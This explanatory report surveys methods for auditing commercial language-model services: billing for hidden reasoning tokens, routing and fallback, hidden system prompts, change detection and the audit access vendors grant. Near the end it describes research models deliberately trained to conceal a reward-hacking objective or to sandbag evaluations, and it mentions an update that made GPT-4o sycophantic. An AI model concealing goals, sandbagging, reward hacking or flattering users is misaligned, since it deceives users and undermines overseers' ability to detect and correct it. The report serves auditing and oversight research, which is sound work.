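The method requires less from the vendor than CoIn does, since the vendor supplies data only once, rather than with every response. But the auditor has to trust that data. The tests used only reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, so the error rates could be quite different for other vendors' models. An auditor would probably also need separate training data for each effort setting, because the same model can reason for much longer at a higher setting and still give the same answer.

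### A test that accumulates evidence

Token counts can be wrong even when the customer sees all the text. The word "Morocco", for example, can be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"), and it looks the same to the customer either way. A vendor could therefore bill for three tokens when the model used one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, October 2025) presents a test for this kind of overbilling.

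For each response, the auditor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write that exact text. The evidence from response i is

E_i = reported number of tokens - estimated average number

The auditor starts with a running score of M_0 = 1 and updates it after each response:

M_i = M_(i-1) × (1 + λ × E_i)

Here λ is a small positive number that determines how strongly each response affects the score. The auditor flags the vendor as soon as the score exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

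If the vendor is honest, E averages zero, so the score doesn't rise on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever exceeding 20. The auditor can therefore check it after every response and stop as soon as there is enough evidence, without increasing the false-alarm rate. Repeated checking would increase that rate in an ordinary test. The guarantee fails if λ is so large that an unusually short response could make the score negative.

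For example, suppose λ is 0.07 and each response has exactly one token too many. The score grows by 7 per cent with each response and passes 20 after 45 responses. With three extra tokens per response, it passes 20 after 16. In practice E varies between responses, so the score moves up and down.

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated vendors that served three open-weight models. For each model, the test raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest vendor. It needed fewer than about 70 responses to detect vendors that split tokens to inflate the count.

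The test is of little use for hidden reasoning, because the auditor needs the text to estimate its length. It suits a host that runs an open-weight reasoning model and displays the reasoning in full. For a closed model, the vendor would have to give the auditor access to the token probabilities.

### Evidence that the vendor doesn't control

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all three methods and found that a dishonest vendor could pass each of them while overbilling substantially, because the audits relied on evidence that the vendor controlled. The methods can still catch careless errors and crude overcharging, and they make fraud harder. But a pass is weak evidence of honesty if the vendor has prepared for the audit.

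An independent meter would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the vendor passes all its billed tokens through a protected chip that counts them and signs the total. The signature would prove how many tokens passed through the chip, but not that the model generated them while answering the customer's question, since the vendor could have sent other text through too. The customer would notice text added to a visible answer but not to hidden reasoning. Hoque and colleagues argue that an auditor needs evidence linking the count to the computation.

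Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, built a prototype that provides such a link. When a vendor accepts a request from a gateway, both sign a record of it. The vendor later issues a receipt stating the token counts, including reasoning tokens, and the charge. To support the receipt, the vendor can either run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running, or commit to the details of the computation at the time and prove them mathematically if an auditor asks. The auditor also matches every accepted request to exactly one receipt, which would reveal a gateway that billed for the same request twice and left out another.

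Across five models, the prototype with signed receipts handled 94 to 107 per cent as many requests as an ordinary system and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. These figures don't include proving the computation. In a separate test of only eight requests, postponing the proofs until an audit cut the added time from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. Without a proof or trusted hardware, a signed receipt shows only that the vendor has committed to the number it reported. The system also depends on vendors and gateways agreeing to install it.

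### What researchers have run on commercial services

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested whether 15 third-party services offering GPT models secretly made visible answers longer. They sent each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. If a service already lengthens its answers, the added instruction should have less effect than usual.

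The test flagged seven services, but the researchers say this is not conclusive because they don't know how the services were configured. All seven were among the ten services that advertised GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini were flagged. The researchers set the thresholds using four open-weight models, so the flags may only mean that the newer GPT models respond less to the added instruction. Running the same questions through OpenAI's own API would help settle this. The test also relies on customers being able to see all the output they pay for, so it cannot check a bill for hidden reasoning.

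| Method | What it checks | What the vendor must supply | Where researchers ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Number and relevance of hidden tokens | A hash tree and sampled fingerprints | DeepSeek-R1 reasoning with fabricated tokens added |
| Predictive auditing | Number of hidden tokens | Examples with true counts | DeepSeek reasoning |
| Sequential test | Token count of visible text | Token probabilities, unless the weights are public | Simulated vendors |
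| Signed receipts with proofs or trusted hardware | Link between the bill and the computation | Receipts and supporting evidence for each request | A prototype |
| Recalculating the bill | Reported counts and published prices | Nothing | Ten commercial gateways |
| Comparing answer lengths | Secret lengthening of visible answers | Nothing | Fifteen commercial services |

Researchers ran only two of the six methods on commercial services. Those two need no help from the vendor, but neither can verify a count of hidden tokens. The published experiments with the other four didn't test commercial services, so they can't show whether any commercial vendor overcounts its reasoning tokens.

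### Whether the summary represents the reasoning

A summary can mislead if it misrepresents the reasoning text, or if the reasoning text is itself a poor account of what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

An auditor can test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a note that a professor favours a particular wrong option. The model switches to that option on 60 questions. When the auditor repeats the questions without the note, the model switches to the same options on only six, so the note probably caused about 54 of the 60 switches. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 20 of the 60 cases, it left out a real influence in at least about 34.

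This experiment works on an open-weight model that displays its full reasoning. On a closed model, the auditor sees only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary omits the note, the auditor knows the summary is an incomplete account of what influenced the answer, but can't tell whether the reasoning omitted the note too. Even if the summary mentions the note, the original reasoning may not have.

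A customer can't use a summary of the hidden reasoning to check whether the reasoning took place or whether the billed token count is right. A vendor could write a plausible summary from the question and answer alone. Many different texts could also have the same summary: "The model compared two methods and chose the simpler one" could describe 400 tokens of reasoning or 4,000.

Genuine reasoning includes false starts and abandoned ideas, so a mismatch between reasoning and answer does not always indicate deception. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model the original text of genuine blocks that CoIn's relevance check had wrongly rejected, the model also misjudged 36.7 per cent of them. This suggests that some real reasoning has little visible connection with the answer, although a language model's classification does not prove it. A good summary might leave such passages out, but the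 customer would still pay for them.

Some vendors give customers the hidden text in encrypted form. When a customer opts out of having responses stored, OpenAI's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block that the customer can send back with the next request. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 4. The customer can't read these blocks, but keeping them might preserve evidence. If the vendor later agreed to decrypt them, an auditor could count the tokens and compare the text with the summary. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the decrypted text was what the model originally generated.

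### Restrictions on eliciting the hidden text

Vendors restrict attempts to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, and Anthropic documents a specific refusal category for such attempts. Hoque and colleagues mention three motives for these restrictions: competitors could train similar models on the reasoning, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might contain private information.

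An auditor with developer access therefore can't plan an audit around recovering the original reasoning. Trying would also produce poor evidence, because any text a model presented as its earlier reasoning would be a new output. It could be a reconstruction, and the auditor would have no original to compare it with, so counting its tokens would not verify the bill.

The restriction can also affect audits unrelated to extraction. An auditor testing accuracy on many-step problems might ask the model to show its working, and a filter could wrongly flag some of these requests as attempts to obtain hidden text. Suppose the filter refuses eight of 100 problems and the model solves 85 of the other 92. If the auditor counts the refusals as wrong answers, the score is 85 per cent instead of 92 per cent, and the lower score might look like evidence of weaker reasoning. The auditor should record the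 refusal category for each response, report refusals separately, and ask only for final answers when the test doesn't need the working.

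## Checking claims about routing, system prompts, updates and behaviour rules

A product can differ from the model it names in several ways. A router may choose among several models for each message, and the vendor may pass a request to another model when a safety filter declines it. The vendor may also add a hidden system prompt, or change the weights, software or settings while keeping the same name.

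### What Anthropic discloses about fallback

Anthropic's newer Claude models have safety filters, which the company calls classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers can opt to have declined requests retried on another model. They can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the policy area involved. Customers who don't opt in get the refusal. Only a classifier can trigger the switch, so a customer whose chosen model is overloaded gets an error instead of being switched. Users of the Claude apps can also opt into automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

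| What happens | What Anthropic discloses in advance | What the response shows |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier declines a request | Which models have classifiers, and for which policy areas | A refusal, usually with the policy area |
| Another model answers instead | How customers opt in, but not the default routing for each model | The model that answered, and every attempt |
| Later turns go straight to the fallback model | That this lasts for about an hour | The model that answered, but no handoff marker |
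| The API drops earlier reasoning that the new model can't read | Which switches between models cause this | Nothing, unless the customer turns on a report |

An auditor has to check more than one field to know which model wrote a response. If a model declines partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. The start of the stream still identifies the requested model, and the fallback model's name appears only in the handoff marker and the final usage record. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

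Fallback can also interfere with repeated tests. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a code calculated from its earlier messages, so an auditor who repeats the same conversation within the hour may keep getting the fallback model. Leaving fallback off during such tests is safer. The vendor writes the field that names the model, so an auditor who doubts that field would need to compare the answers with those of the named model, using the two-sample tests described earlier.

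### Signs of a hidden system prompt

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that xAI's Grok chatbot ran with altered system prompts on the social network X three times in 2025. Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

The reported number of input tokens can reveal added text. A one-letter message should take only a few tokens, including the formatting around it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) excluded endpoints that counted more than 10 input tokens for a single letter. If an endpoint reports 300, someone has probably added a prompt. A low count is weaker evidence that no prompt was added, because a host can leave its own prompt out of the count.

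### Monitoring an endpoint over time

Regular monitoring extends the earlier test in which an auditor repeats the same prompts weeks apart.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and fix every setting the API allows.
2. Collect enough responses to learn how much they normally vary.
3. Send the same prompts again at regular intervals.
4. Test whether the new responses differ from the old ones by more than the normal variation.
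5. After an alarm, run a larger test and check the vendor's published list of changes.

Cost is the main obstacle. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. False alarms are another obstacle, since an hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag an unchanged endpoint about 438 times a year.

### Log-probability tracking

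Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper, because each response contains several precise numbers as well as a randomly chosen token. The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature 0, so the method averages them over several requests. It then calculates

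S = (1/n) × sum over i of |a_i - b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens.

In the three-city example, the log-probabilities at temperature 1 are -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41. Suppose a month later they average -0.45, -1.33 and -2.31. The differences are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10, so S is 0.073. To see whether that is unusually large, the auditor pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If only 8 of 1,000 splits give a value of 0.073 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who could only count how often the model answered "Paris" would need nearly 5,000 responses at each date to detect the same change four times out of five.

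To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one (guessing would score 0.5).

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
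|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| The MMD test on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions only worked reliably when one in 16 was removed, and the MMD test when half were. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a cheaper form of further training that changes the weights much less.

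Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

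An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the host had altered how it converts tokens into text. The method can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. Its biggest limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

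### Monitoring without log-probabilities

B3IT, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs only the text of the responses. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, the rounding differences described earlier make the first token vary, and even a small change to the model can break the tie.

Suppose two tokens each score 5.00 and an update raises one of them to 5.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of the two would rise from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and an auditor would need more than 600,000 answers at each date to detect the difference. At temperature 0, the token would appear every time after the update, as long as rounding differences are smaller than 0.01.

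To find suitable prompts, the method sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then sends each prompt three times at every later check. Three matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence that the tie has broken, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives three matching ones a quarter of the time. If all five ties were unbroken, all five prompts would give matching answers only about once in a thousand checks.

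In tests on nine small open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest alternative that used only text, the MMD test at temperature 0, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers found at least one tied prompt on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The other seven have not been directly confirmed in this way.

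The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model generated. It also works best at the lowest temperature, so it is poorly suited to the newest closed models, many of which hide their reasoning and don't let customers set the temperature. Auditors of these models have to compare whole answers or test scores, which cost more and are harder to interpret.

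### Changed habits and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and sensitive questions. OpenAI offered the versions as separate snapshots, so the study didn't uncover a secret change. The study became well known for testing whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent correctly in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

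All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original study contained no evidence of lost ability. It made a similar objection to the programming test. The June version added explanatory text around its code, and the original researchers counted this as a failure because the answer wouldn't run as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

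In a revised version of the study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, which is close to guessing. This doesn't refute the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30. The revised study drew its composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95 per cent of composites have such a factor and more than half are even. The March version may have recognised these easy composites without being able to test hard ones.

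Both teams found that the June version had stopped working step by step when asked to. The average length of its answers on the revised test fell from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers left out the request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent, so most of its lead over the June version depended on writing the steps out. GPT-3.5's score rose instead, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent, after it began giving its reasoning before its answer rather than after.

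A lower score on fixed prompts is therefore good evidence that behaviour has changed, but not that the model can do less. An auditor who wants to show lost ability should use equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" answers, try several wordings, and score correctness separately from format. The distinction may not matter much to customers, because a program that relied on the old behaviour can break either way.

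### Changes that users noticed first

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that some of their messages were going to a different model from the one they had chosen. One user's account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, attributes the discovery to telemetry (technical data about the service's operation) that named a model "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked.

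The users were right about the switching, but some of their other conclusions went beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported accusations that OpenAI was secretly using inferior models. Users can't tell from a model's name in telemetry that its answers are worse, and Turley's statement didn't mention "gpt-5-chat-safety". The routing wasn't entirely secret. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already described such routing for cases of "acute distress", although Turley's statement covered a much wider range of conversations.

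A month earlier, Claude users had begun to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three separate faults. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Of the two problems mentioned earlier, another fault caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, and the third caused the skipped likely tokens.

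Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small outside test could easily have missed it too. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, a test of 100 independent requests would have had a 45 per cent chance of including no misrouted ones. The requests also weren't independent, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One auditor might therefore have seen the fault repeatedly while another never saw it. The chance of detection also depended on the service, since misrouting on Amazon Bedrock never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

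Anthropic cites user reports in its explanation but no outside measurements, so there is no independent test to compare it with. It also says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The three faults could explain the complaints without any such reduction, but outsiders can't confirm the statement from the model's responses.

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product.

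| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| System prompt limited most final answers to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

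Anthropic had announced the first change in the product, but the second was a bug. Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because discarding the reasoning stopped the service from reusing work it had already done on the conversation.

As in 2025, Anthropic credits user reports and cites no outside measurements. It says the API was unaffected, so an auditor monitoring the same models through the API would have found nothing and might have wrongly dismissed the complaints. Users who blamed the model itself would also have been wrong. To catch the bug, an auditor would have had to leave a Claude Code session idle for more than an hour and then continue it. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered with their tests.

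### Testing published behaviour rules

Some vendors publish rules for how their models should behave, and an update can make a model break those rules even though its name stays the same. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users), contrary to OpenAI's rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated method of testing for such violations.

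1. A language model takes one statement from the rules, such as an instruction to be "rationally optimistic", and writes prompts that test it.
2. The model under test answers the prompts.
3. A judge model reads the statement, examples of good and bad answers, and the response. It decides whether the response follows the statement.

For the main result, a developer's model answers the prompts and also judges the answers against that developer's own rules. The researchers consider this a minimum standard, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgement. They tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement. Three of the developers had published rules that the researchers considered suitable.

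| Rules | Statements | Prompts | Share of answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google (Sparrow) | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These shares don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. They also used GPT-4.1 as the model under test while generating the prompts, which may have made the prompts harder for OpenAI's models than for others. The Google rules date from 2022 and were written for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so the low score is weak evidence that Google broke a promise about Gemini.

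Results for individual statements are also imprecise. If a model follows a statement in 15 of 20 answers, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from about 53 to 89 per cent.

Judge models can apply a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's statements required the model to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule as well as the judges. A low score can therefore mean that the model misbehaved, that the judge misapplied the rule, or that the vendor wrote the rule badly.

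Using the same model to answer and to judge is also a problem, because a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and then approve its own answer. The researchers also averaged the verdicts of three judges from different vendors and got similar overall scores. This makes it less likely that the scores came from a model favouring its own answers, but the three judges could still make the same mistakes.

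The effect of judging errors can be large. If a is the true share of compliant answers, f the share of compliant answers that the judge wrongly fails, and m the share of violations that it wrongly passes, the reported score is

a × (1 - f) + (1 - a) × m

Suppose two vendors' models both follow their rules 90 per cent of the time, and both judges miss 20 per cent of violations. If one judge wrongly fails 10 per cent of compliant answers and the other 2 per cent, the models will score 83 and 90 per cent. That gap is larger than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in the table. To correct the scores, an auditor would need people to label a random sample of each model's answers, then use those labels to estimate both error rates for each judge.

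## What audit access adds to developer access

An auditor who sees only a closed model's responses can't establish its temperature, count its hidden reasoning tokens or find out whether a background monitor is running. The vendor could settle all three questions by giving the auditor access that paying customers don't get. Some claims would require access to the model's weights, but many could be checked with a log or a configuration file.

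### What an auditor may be given

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 kinds of evidence that a company could give an auditor, from output probabilities to board minutes. The table covers those most useful for checking statements about deployed models. The middle column applies to closed models unless it mentions open weights.

| What the auditor gets | Do API customers have it? | Vendor claim it makes checkable |
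|---|---|---|
| Higher rate limits | No, they have standard limits | The model or temperature is as stated, with no small departures |
| Fixed model versions | Often, until the vendor retires them | A named version has not changed |
| Log-probabilities | On some models, but not OpenAI's newest | A named version has not changed, at much lower cost |
| Raw reasoning | Not from OpenAI or Anthropic; some hosts of open-weight models show it | The reasoning-token count is right and the summary is accurate |
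| Versions without safety classifiers | No | The model lacks an ability, rather than having a filter that blocks it |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | On some models | Training removed an ability rather than hiding it |
| Activations and weights | Only if the weights are public | The model is the one named, and no update has altered it |
| Training data | No | The vendor left certain material out |
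| Logs of real use | Only their own | Another model answers only a stated share of requests; monitoring is running |
| Source code of the service | No | The sampler, system prompt and billing work as described |
| Interviews with staff | No | The vendor follows its own procedures for changing a model |

An auditor who can read the model's scores before sampling can calculate the temperature, which can't be determined from outside. The temperature is the difference between two words' scores divided by the log-ratio of their frequencies in the answers. If that log-ratio is 2 for "Paris" and "Lyon", scores of 4 and 2 mean a temperature of (4 - 2)/2 = 1, and scores of 2 and 1 mean 0.5. The auditor could also get the temperature from the sampler's code and settings, without sending any requests.

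Higher rate limits make the existing tests more sensitive. The 100-request test in the three-city example usually missed a temperature of 0.9, but a test with about 1,500 requests would detect it four times out of five. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the limits on commercial APIs may keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

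An auditor who has the weights can check for an update without sending any prompts, by hashing the weight files on two dates and comparing the hashes. This would detect even a replacement that gave the same probabilities on every prompt. It wouldn't detect a new system prompt, a lower temperature or a faulty router, and the auditor would still have to confirm that the model answering the public's requests was loaded from those files.

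Logs are better evidence for claims about routing. A small outside test could easily have missed the Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025, but a log of which server handled each request would have shown what share were misrouted. Logs and routing code could also help an auditor check Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand. Interviews are weaker evidence because they produce more statements that need checking, but an auditor can use them to learn which logs and settings to ask for.

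### Three ways of classifying access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and added two more. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any process on a model but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

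The two 2026 papers kept the three colours but sorted some items differently.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores or probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Raw reasoning | Not classified | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Not classified | Grey-box, or white-box if the evaluator also sets the training objective |
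| All activations | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | White-box | On a separate scale for information |

These differences matter when an evaluator describes its access in one word. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reports that OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Under Brundage and colleagues' glossary, the raw reasoning makes this grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues would call it black-box. A list of what the evaluator received is therefore more useful than a label such as "grey-box". Casper and colleagues similarly argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the access and methods behind it.

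Charnock and colleagues measure information and time separately from access to the model. For deployment settings, minimal information means the system prompt and the tools the model can use. Substantial information adds details such as sampling settings, and comprehensive information adds the design of the software around the model. Their three overall levels pair black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial and white-box with comprehensive. Even at the lowest level, an auditor would therefore learn whether a hidden system prompt exists, which customers can only infer from token counts.

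Too little time can limit an audit as much as too little access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Brundage and colleagues also have a scale, but theirs measures how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. The first of its four levels corresponds to the best current practice, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The researchers consider the top two levels unachievable at present. An audit with access to every weight and activation could still rank low on this scale, for example if the company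 hid a second model that served some of the public's requests.

### The argument for looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. An auditor with white-box access can instead search for failures using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. This works less well for text than for images, because text changes by whole tokens. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches are competitive on language models, but argue that the two approaches find different failures.

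From outputs alone, an auditor also can't tell which part of a system caused a behaviour, such as whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. A vendor that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A model's explanation of its answer often doesn't reflect how it produced that answer.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as an example of why access to activations is valuable. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because a model can't adapt to something it hasn't represented. But the classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier.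 If it succeeds, the auditor learns only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access in any audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and works regardless of the system's internals. This is compatible with the view that black-box access alone is not sufficient.

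For claims about deployed products, though, the case for testing outputs is stronger than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 came from the product around the model, so an auditor could not have found them by examining the model's weights. An auditor could have noticed them by using the product and explained them with the source code and a record of changes.

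### Security, cost and secured access

Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a closed model's architecture. A version without safety training could help a malicious evaluator do harm. Supervising an evaluation takes staff time and can delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model during a long evaluation, the tested version may differ too much from the released one.

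A company can also argue that deeper access isn't worth the risk. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for claims about performance, but performance tests can't establish which temperature the sampler uses or whether a monitor is running.

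Casper and colleagues' main reply is that auditors can examine a model without being able to take a copy of it, and they describe an interface for doing this.

1. The company gives the auditor a mock model and mock data, with no restrictions.
2. The auditor writes and debugs the tests on these.
3. The company runs the finished tests on the real model and returns the results.

Having the company run the tests protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that it used the right model and returned the results unaltered. It is also hard to decide which results are safe to return, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. One proposal is to give companies a procedure for objecting to particular requests.

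Auditors could instead work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors might pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly recruit. They admit it is unclear whether companies could hold outsiders to the same rules without new laws.

Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), also prefer on-site work but consider it unfeasible for now. They propose remote evaluation with several protections, including secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer), differential privacy (random noise added to results so that they reveal little about any one item), and contracts that bind the evaluator. They also show that many techniques need much less than full access. For example, an evaluator who could see only one layer of a model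 could use several tools for interpreting its activations.

The main obstacle is practical. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on large models. But auditors could check many of the claims in the first table without such tools. A vendor could show an auditor its sampler settings, or a month of routing records with the customers' text removed, without exposing any model weights.

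### Auditing games

Researchers can measure the value of access by training a known behaviour into a model and seeing who finds it. In the best-known of these auditing games, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025) trained a model to have reward hacking as an objective and to conceal this. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing the intended task. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

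The game showed that a team can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to measure how often teams succeed. With three successes out of four, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams can't repeat the search with different tools once they know the answer. The game also didn't include any models without a concealed objective, so it couldn't test for false alarms.

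*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both honest models and models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the ones that did.

| Phase | What the auditors could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
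| 2 | Train the models as well | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

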